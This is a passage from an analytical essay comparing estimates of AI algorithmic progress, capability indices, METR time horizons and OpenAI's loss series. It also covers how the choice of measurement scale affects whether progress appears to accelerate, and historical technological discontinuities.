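3. Convert the yearly change in b into a saving in compute. To keep C constant while b rises by Δb, log F must fall by Δb / k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

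With a k of 0.168 and a Δb of 0.297, the result is exp(1.77), or about 6 times a year.

Only three families had enough data for the first step, all of them generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each. They give quite different answers:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly change in b | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
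| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The overall range of 1 to 50 times comes largely from k, which affects the result twice. A lower k means that compute explains less of the rise in capability, which leaves more for algorithms and raises Δb. The formula then divides this larger Δb by the smaller k, and the exponential magnifies the result. If G is the yearly rise in frontier capability and R is the factor by which training compute grows each year, then Δb = G − k × log R, and the whole calculation reduces to

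efficiency gain = exp(G / k) / R

Suppose capability rises by 0.6 units a year and compute grows fivefold a year. The same data on frontier models then imply that efficiency grows 4-fold a year if k is 0.20, 7-fold if it is 0.168, and 30-fold if it is 0.12. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure, which is far above earlier estimates, but they found no strong reason to exclude it.

At constant training compute, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. This estimate varies less than the one that expresses the same progress as a saving in compute, because it avoids the last division by k. Its range covers a factor of 5, whereas the range for the compute saving covers a factor of 50.

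The estimate also depends on which models are tracked. The central estimate of 6 times a year is based on the models that set records for capability, whatever they cost to train. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, which are the most efficient for their size even if they set no capability record. This frontier of algorithmic quality improved faster, at about 9 times a year, with estimates from 3 to 40.

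### Catching up and moving ahead

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. The analysis uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of about ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any model before them. The median slope across levels gives a factor of 16 a year, and a mean with subjective weights gives about 60. The estimates count gains from training after the pre-training stage, but the data mostly leave out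 the compute used for it.

The slopes for individual levels vary widely. The compute needed to score 50 points fell at a rate of 2 times a year, while the compute needed to score 45 points fell at a rate of 30,000 times a year. The 45-point line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a vast amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, according to outside estimates. Anthropic already had more efficient methods and released its model second, so the steep slope reflects the order of the releases rather than a tenfold improvement discovered in that week.

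One reader objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B drove the whole result, because their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with more compute. The researcher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16 times and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44, and the reader accepted that the objection was wrong. The reader still considered the method unreliable, given how scattered its results were, and thought it exaggerated progress because developers of later models may have trained more directly for the benchmarks. The researcher's and reader's forecasts for the year to September 2026 were quite close. The researcher expected the compute needed for a particular score to fall by a factor of 20, and the reader expected a factor of about 13.

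A comparison of two Alibaba models gives some support to a high estimate. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, trained it with roughly a tenth of the compute and got better results. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so part of the compute saved in training is used up when people run the model.

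Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to the most capable models anyone can build. It is harder to measure than catch-up because it requires knowing how well the old methods would have performed with today's compute. Developers rarely test this at full size, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

Catch-up can easily be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and may know roughly how the leader got there. It can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation needs a larger model to copy, so it can reduce the compute needed to match last year's capabilities without helping anyone build a better frontier model. The rate of catch-up is therefore the right baseline for estimating how soon many developers will have a dangerous capability, while the frontier rate matters more for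 the feedback loop in AI research.

### Savings that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, but say they lacked the data to test this. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the assumption fails for the most important innovations.

Some of these experiments were ablations, in which researchers undo one improvement and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Most of the individual changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they improved it by a factor of 7.9 over an older type of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. The effects of several improvements evidently overlap, so combining separately published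 gains will overstate progress.

The researchers then trained networks of several sizes. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it needed 29 times as much to reach a harder target. They extrapolated a gap of about 77 times for the training runs of 2017. But a transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017 improved with scale in almost the same way as a modern one, so the later improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

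From these results and published estimates, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain out of the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Moving to an early form of the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long and the experiments could have missed innovations that help only in very large models.

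If compute savings grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one at a certain amount of compute, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, which is tenfold about every 20 months. As long as developers keep scaling up at that rate, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 20 months when measured against the old method, even without further algorithmic advances, but stays constant when measured against the new one.

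Even in a long record, faster growth in compute can look like faster algorithmic progress. If developers started to increase their compute tenfold every 10 months, efficiency relative to the old method would double every 10 months too. Comparing new and old methods at the same amount of compute guards against this. A commenter on a forum post about the subject pointed out that a dataset with models of many sizes from every year allows such a comparison in principle. However, date and compute rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate in practice.

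### What the estimates include

That post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), argues that three similar estimates agree only by coincidence. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, which Byrnes attributes mostly to the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, a halving every 6 months, but Byrnes thinks this probably counts some gains twice. A study of the cost of running models found an improvement of about threefold a year, a halving every 7.5 months, which Byrnes attributes mostly to distillation.

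Byrnes sorts progress into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the transformer itself, he thinks these have probably made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Methods that let a model handle long texts. They are probably very important, but he has no way to put a number on them.
- Optimisation for particular hardware. This takes constant work but has a ceiling, because a chip cannot be more than fully used.
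- Better training data, including material from paid experts and from other AI models.
- New kinds of training and use, such as reasoning at length before answering, which he does not think can sensibly be expressed as efficiency.

In his example of double counting, a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers utilisation to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They may fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who also counts the full capacity of the new chips as growth in compute counts the same gain twice. One record of large training runs is consistent with this example, with utilisation mostly between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025 and no strong upward trend.

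Byrnes also checked his account against nanochat, a small open-source project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training cost about $43,000 for GPT-2 and $73 for nanochat, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this fall could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data. With those factors, the core algorithm improved by 26% a year. Including optimisation and data raises the gain to 93% a year, nearly three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. He chose these factors to show that his account was possible and did not measure them.

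Byrnes describes himself as far from an expert, and readers disputed several of his points. One reader listed more than a dozen innovations in recent Chinese models that the ablation experiments had left out, including an optimiser called Muon that may be worth a factor of 2 by itself. One of the researchers behind those experiments replied that they covered only innovations up to mid-2023. Another reader rejected the fifth category, arguing that if training in reasoning lets a small model match a larger one without it, the training saves compute at a given level of performance, which is how most studies define algorithmic progress.

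Both positions are consistent, but they give different answers about reasoning models. These models were a large burst of algorithmic progress under the broad definition, but would hardly count under a baseline restricted to the core learning algorithm. Amodei's remarks show how changing the definition can produce an apparent acceleration. He cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year and guessed 4 times a year for 2025. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the logarithmic rate rose by a factor of 2.7. But he noted that the earlier figure left out efficiency and hardware, so comparing the two can't establish how much of the rise was real. He did believe that progress had sped up.

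### OpenAI's perplexity series

Most of these estimates rely on outside guesses about how companies trained their models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, provided a rare series of internal measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and its logarithm is the loss. On OpenAI code that the models had not trained on, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the later model about 47%.

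*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the series of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the newest model, which OpenAI uses only internally. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) draws the more modest conclusion that gains from pre-training have not stopped, contrary to what many people had suspected.

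The ratio of 7.1 depends heavily on the reference period. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, released a few months apart, the loss fell by about 0.08, which is more than three years' progress at 0.022 a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the loss then changed little for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2. A baseline that began with GPT-4 would have a slope near zero before the break, which would make the slope ratio very large. The exception in this flat period is GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025 with a score similar to that of the later GPT-5.5. If only record-setting models counted, part of the improvement would date to 2025.

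OpenAI's older models divided text into tokens differently from its newer ones, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokens were 5% longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and an unchanged model would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide two years of progress at the old rate and make the plateau look flatter than it was. Measuring the loss per byte of text would solve this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the whole curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out.

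Companies can be compared when they use the same test and the same tokens. Microsoft, which had access to both, reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Otherwise, a company that trains on more code will do better on a test made of code, whether or not its algorithms are more efficient. The same could happen between models in OpenAI's series if the share of code in its training data changed.

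The floor of the loss is also unknown, and it strongly affects how much effective compute a given improvement represents. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as effective compute to the power −0.1, an exponent invented for this example. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 then corresponds to 6 times as much effective compute if the floor is zero, and 95 times as much if it is 0.5. A floor makes the curve flatten as models approach it, so it cannot explain why the loss began to fall faster. It would mean that effective compute has recently accelerated even more than the slopes suggest.

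The series is good evidence that OpenAI's base models began to improve faster on this test in 2026. It can't be used to calculate a rate of algorithmic progress, because OpenAI did not publish the models' training compute or size. In Ho and colleagues' terms, the series shows something like C, but not F or b. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It does not say how much of the acceleration came from research and how much from compute.

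The loss also doesn't reflect most of what happens after pre-training. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reasoning made OpenAI's models far more capable. Pachocki argues that lower perplexity eventually produces new abilities, and says that a model at about 0.76 suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics. thezvi accepts the observation but points out that many things were improving at the same time, so it does not show that the lower loss was the cause.

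### Detecting a doubling

The estimates differ by much more than the change that a warning system would have to find:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer | 1.3 times | 32 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier of capability | 6 times | 4.6 months |
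| Ho and colleagues | Frontier of algorithmic quality | 9 times | 3.8 months |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | about 60 times | 2 months |

On a logarithmic scale, the fastest rate in the table is about 15 times the slowest. If an analyst took the historical 2.8 times a year as the baseline and then measured catch-up progress at 16 times a year, the slope ratio would be 2.7 even if progress had not sped up. A test for a doubling of the slope therefore has to measure both periods in the same way.

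Much of the uncertainty cancels when the same method is used for both periods. The logarithmic rate of progress is Δb / k, so if k is the same in both periods, it drops out of the ratio and affects only the calculation of Δb. In the earlier example, capability rose by 0.6 units and compute grew fivefold each year, which implied algorithmic progress of 4 to 30 times a year, depending on k. If capability starts to rise by 1.2 units a year while compute growth stays the same, the new logarithmic rate is 2.5 to 3.2 times the old one for all three values of k. An analyst can therefore estimate the speedup fairly well while knowing the absolute rate only roughly. This fails if the new algorithms change k, as scale-dependent innovations do.

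Growth in compute also raises a capability index, so the index understates a change in the pace of algorithmic progress. If only the algorithmic part of the 0.6 units doubled, the index would rise by 0.9 to 1.0 units a year, or 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as before. A detector that triggers only when the index's growth rate doubles would miss this doubling of algorithmic progress. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch it but would also produce more false alarms, including some caused by faster growth in compute. Analysts could remove the false alarms caused by compute if they knew each new model's training compute, but companies no longer routinely publish those figures.

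## Capability scores, time horizons and the choice of scale

When analysts lack figures for training compute, they usually look for breaks in the trend in model capabilities rather than in training efficiency. Capability data are plentiful because anyone with access to a model can test it, but a break could come from faster growth in compute as well as from better algorithms.

Single benchmarks are poor measures of long-run progress. Most saturate within a few years or even months, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. A benchmark that is too hard can't separate models either. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Capability indices and time horizons are two ways to measure progress over longer periods.

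### Stitching benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the model that Ho and colleagues developed:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Solving for C gives

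C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

In an invented example, an old model and a new model have never taken the same test, but a third model links them:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Linking | 88% | 12% |
| New | not tested | 73% |

Suppose the easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and both slopes are 1. The old model then has a capability of 0, and the linking model, which scores 88% on the easy benchmark, has a capability of 2. The linking model scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 2 units below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 4. The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 5.

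If the hard benchmark's slope is 2 instead of 1, its difficulty is 3 and the new model's capability is 3.5. The gain from the linking model to the new one halves, from 3 units to 1.5, although every score is the same. A second linking model could show which slope is correct. If it scored 95% on the easy benchmark, its capability would be about 3, and it should score 27% on the hard one if the slope is 1, or 50% if the slope is 2.

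Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on their scale and about 150 on Epoch AI's published one, but this difference doesn't affect slope ratios.

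### When the newest model outgrows the tests

The index is least reliable for the newest models, which are the ones that matter for detecting a recent break. With a slope of 1, an error that raises a score from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 units to estimated capability, while one that raises it from 95% to 97% adds 0.53. Models 5 and 8 units above a benchmark's difficulty would score 99.3% and 99.97%, too close to tell apart in practice. Faulty questions can also stop scores from reaching 100%. If a new model scores near the maximum on every test in the index, its estimated capability may be too low, which would make progress seem to slow.

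Adding harder benchmarks helps only after some models start to do well on them. Until then, most scores sit on the flat lower end of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this made them overestimate the difficulty of their newest benchmarks. In the invented example, suppose the linking model had scored 1% on the hard benchmark. A score of 2% instead would have lowered both the benchmark's estimated difficulty and the new model's estimated capability by 0.7 units. An apparent break can therefore shrink or grow as scores from later models come in, even if nobody retests the model that produced it.

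The choice of benchmarks also matters because the index combines many skills into one number. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore favour Anthropic's models. If coding improves faster than other skills, a growing share of coding benchmarks would also make overall progress look faster.

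### Measuring difficulty in human time

Time horizons replace the index's arbitrary unit with a familiar one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality testing.
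2. It runs the AI model six times on each task and checks for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time t:

   P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

4. The value of h, where the curve crosses 50%, is the 50% time horizon.

This equation is almost the same as the index's, with ln h as capability and ln t as difficulty. The main difference is that difficulty comes from timing people rather than from AI models' scores. The slope β determines the spacing between horizons at different success rates. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

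A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do every two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original scale. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January note, METR (2026) reports that horizons are fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

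### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

Since May 2026, METR has warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, partly because it has too few long tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the earlier version. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes a similar shortage between one and four hours, the range of the best models in 2025, which contained only 14 tasks. With so few tasks, some lucky successes can noticeably lengthen a model's measured horizon.

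If a model solves most of the long tasks too, METR has few failures to locate the 50% point, and the estimated horizon depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Errors in the human completion times may also inflate the longest horizons. One approach suggests that correcting these errors would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

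Better performance can even lower a model's fitted time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some short tasks, and changing those failures to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay supported by Forethought. The failures flatten the fitted curve, so without them it is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

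Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR moved to the larger suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The estimated growth rate for the same period was therefore 1.2 times as high on a logarithmic scale, mainly because of different tasks and random variation between runs.

Errors that affect all tasks equally do less harm to the trend. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, because METR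 had not released the necessary data. If they did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the measured doubling time would be wrong.

Even the larger suite was nearly saturated soon after its release, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These capabilities also "are getting harder to measure", according to its full title. The update includes more open-ended tasks and others with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful,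 and AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Such tasks extend the measure to work that matters for AI research, but they are harder to score. METR can check automatically whether a program runs, but a person has to judge whether an evaluation is useful. Timing people on tasks that take weeks is also expensive, so the longest part of the scale is likely to depend more on estimates.

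### Straight on one scale, curved on another

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts of the quantity measured, as with temperature in degrees Celsius. Claims about acceleration assume such a scale because they compare the sizes of different gains. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Any increasing transformation of the scores, such as squaring them when they are all positive, preserves that order but can change the relative sizes of the gaps between models.

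Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion between their index and METR's horizons in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The fit is fairly close, with an R² of 0.85, meaning that the index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Starting from GPT-4's score of 1.60, steady growth at that rate gives:

| Year | Capability C | Yearly gain in C | Horizon in minutes | Yearly gain in minutes |
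|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | | 4 | |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 218 | 189 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 1,657 | 1,439 |

The capability column shows a steady rise with no acceleration. The time horizon measured in minutes does accelerate, with each year's gain 7.6 times the previous one. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon also rises in a straight line, with a doubling time of about four months. All three scales rank the same models in the same order.

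Measuring progress in raw minutes also gives odd results, as the Forethought-supported essay points out. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, this update would be a larger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings.

Rescaling can turn any series that always rises into a straight line. The invented index from the first section gains 10 points a year up to a score of 130 and 20 a year after that. If every point above 130 counts as half a point, the index gains 10 points a year throughout and the break disappears. In general, if the score C(t) always increases with time t, its inverse function converts each score to the date when the frontier reached it, and dates advance at a constant rate.

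But not all transformations are equally plausible. Removing the break required a rescaling with a sharp bend at exactly 130. A smooth rescaling f cannot do this. By the chain rule, the rate of progress on the new scale is

f′(C) × (rate of progress on the old scale)

C is the same just before and just after a sudden break, so f′(C) is the same too and cancels when one rate is divided by the other. The slope ratio at the break therefore stays at 2 on every smooth scale, as long as f′(C) is not zero. An abrupt break is better evidence of acceleration than a gradual upward bend, because a smooth change of scale can create or remove a gradual bend.

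This protection is weaker in practice. Analysts cannot measure the rate at a single moment, so they compare averages over a year or more on each side of it. Over that time C changes, so f′(C) no longer cancels exactly. The faster progress is, the more of the scale each period covers and the more the scale's shape matters. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is subject to this problem because it uses AECI, which The Indian Express describes as Anthropic's version of the index.

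The choice of scale also affects whether success rates on actual research work appear to have improved more on shorter or longer tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, estimated success on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The shorter tasks improved slightly more in percentage points, by 23 against 22, but the longer ones improved more as a ratio, by a factor of 2.7 against 2.0. On the curve that Ho and colleagues use, the gain is also larger for the longer tasks, at 1.3 units against 1.0 if the slope is 1. These figures alone are not enough to tell which comparison is right.

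### Whether capability has a natural unit

The Forethought-supported essay argues that general capability has no interval scale. If one person scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, that is evidence that the first is better at mathematics, but it does not mean they are 50% better. By the same reasoning, an AI index can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

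The equation behind the index may not solve this problem, because its S-shaped curve is an assumption. With a slope of 1, the curve places scores of 50%, 73% and 88% one unit apart. On a straight line, the step from 73% to 88% would be only about two-thirds as large as the step from 50% to 73%. Ho and colleagues found that the two fit the data almost equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the S-shaped curve and 0.868 for a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%.

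According to the essay, the choice of scale probably doesn't matter much for the overall trend. Even replacing each index score with the model's rank gives a series that correlates at about 0.97 with the original. The more serious concern is that benchmark designers write tests that can distinguish between current models, and those tests then define the scale on which later models seem to improve.

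This could have affected both the index and the time horizon in 2024, when each appeared to speed up. New benchmarks increasingly tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers introduced models trained for those skills. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The tasks in METR's suite change in a similar way as they get harder. The easiest quarter consists mostly of single software actions that people complete quickly, while most of the rest are longer tasks with many actions. If a task needs 20 steps in a row, raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 97% raises that of the whole task from 36% to 54%. As the best models moved from short tasks to long ones, a steady gain in reliability on each step could have produced faster growth in measured performance.

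If so, the index and the horizon agree partly because they have the same fault, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The essay calls this explanation far from conclusive. The strongest reason to doubt it is that the index estimates a separate slope for each benchmark to prevent steep benchmarks from exaggerating progress. In the invented example, raising the hard benchmark's slope lowered the new model's capability score. The steeper slopes would cause a false break only if the estimates were wrong or the index had started to measure a different mix of skills.

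### Anchoring the scale

One option is to tie the scale to a quantity with its own unit, such as the time a task takes humans, but equal multiples of human time are not always equal steps for an AI model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the relation from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that difficulty for AI rises roughly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

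If a model improved steadily, its horizon would grow quickly across this flat stretch and then appear to slow down. Ho and colleagues' conversion gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a horizon of about 4 minutes and OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) one of about 30 minutes, so the flat stretch may have exaggerated the growth of horizons between those releases. It cannot explain rapid growth beyond 30 minutes.

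Horizons measured in human time also depend on which tasks people choose. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons predicted from index scores with results from companies' own research. At an 80% success rate, he puts the real horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The predicted horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If these ratios stayed constant, the doubling time would be unchanged. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. If he is right, the doubling time on tidy, automatically scored tasks is a poor baseline for progress in research.

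An analyst could also anchor the scale to effective compute, defining one unit of progress as the gain that a tenfold increase in training compute would have brought with the old algorithms. Equal steps on the scale then have a definite meaning, and a break in the trend means that developers are gaining more units each year. Data for this are scarce, as they are for any estimate of algorithmic progress at the frontier. A tenfold increase in effective compute also does not necessarily make a model ten times as useful.

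A scale based on research effort would relate more directly to the feedback loop. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If the company repeated the survey for each generation of models, it could measure progress in terms of research resources. But these are stated preferences, and measured effects on productivity can be quite different. During a period when time horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

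According to the essay, economic measures are the least bad option because what people pay for a better model has a clear meaning, even if the model's capability does not. Yet prices and revenue also depend on competition, subsidies and how quickly customers adopt new products, so a break in revenue could occur without a change in the pace of AI research.

A more cautious approach is to accept that no single scale is right and require a break to appear on several. This works best when the measures differ in their tasks, scoring and assumptions about scale. An index dominated by coding benchmarks and a time horizon measured on coding tasks are not fully independent tests. It is more useful to pair either one with the prediction loss that OpenAI published for its own code, which does not depend on benchmark tasks or human completion times. However, loss also has a scale problem, since equal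 reductions need not be equal gains in capability.

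## One-off jumps and how their size is measured

A gain of 10 index points, a fourfold longer time horizon and a fall of 0.05 in loss have no unit in common. Dividing each by the earlier rate of progress on the same measure turns all three into lengths of time. The size of a jump is then the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrive in one step:

size in years = (new value − value the old trend gives for that date) / old yearly rate

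The invented index jumped 10 points above a trend of 10 points a year, so the jump equals one year of progress at the trend rate. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the formula uses the logarithms of the values. If time horizons double every seven months and a new model's horizon is four times as long as the trend predicts, the model is two doublings, or 14 months, ahead of the trend.

### AI Impacts' survey of past technologies

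The research group AI Impacts (2015) conducted the broadest historical survey of such jumps to estimate how likely AI was to advance abruptly on the way to human-level ability. For each technology, the group chose a metric, such as the longest bridge span or the speed of a message across the Atlantic, and collected its successive records. It extrapolated from earlier records, usually with a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new record was. A lead of more than 10 years counted as a discontinuity, and one of more than 100 years as a large discontinuity. A discontinuity is robust if it still qualifies after slight changes to the extrapolation.

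| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Metrics with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Only ten events produced the large and robust discontinuities, because one event can set records on several metrics. Columbus's second voyage, for instance, appears in the survey as a jump for passengers, messages and military payloads.

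Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Their energy per unit of weight exceeded that of earlier explosives by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. That rate would have to be underestimated by a factor of 70 to reduce the jump to a century of progress. But the jump depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons do not clearly appear to have made explosives more cost-effective, though the evidence on cost is weak.

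Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is a doubtful example of a one-off jump. AI Impacts estimates that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton ginned per person per day. But innovations of 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of more than a thousand years each on the same metric, and these could easily result from gaps in the early records. The records are also too poor to give a reliable past rate of progress for judging Whitney's machine.

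The survey found no discontinuity in its two AI cases. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was not 10 years ahead of the trend in error rates, although that trend came from only two years of contest results. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump equal to 10 years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

AI Impacts chose technologies because it thought they might have jumped, and in 2015 it offered a bounty for suggestions. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar technologies. About a third of the metrics had a large and robust discontinuity, but the share would probably be lower for technologies picked at random. The chance of such a jump in any given year is also far lower than a third, because that share covers each metric's whole record, and several of the records run for centuries.

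### Sensitivity to the past rate

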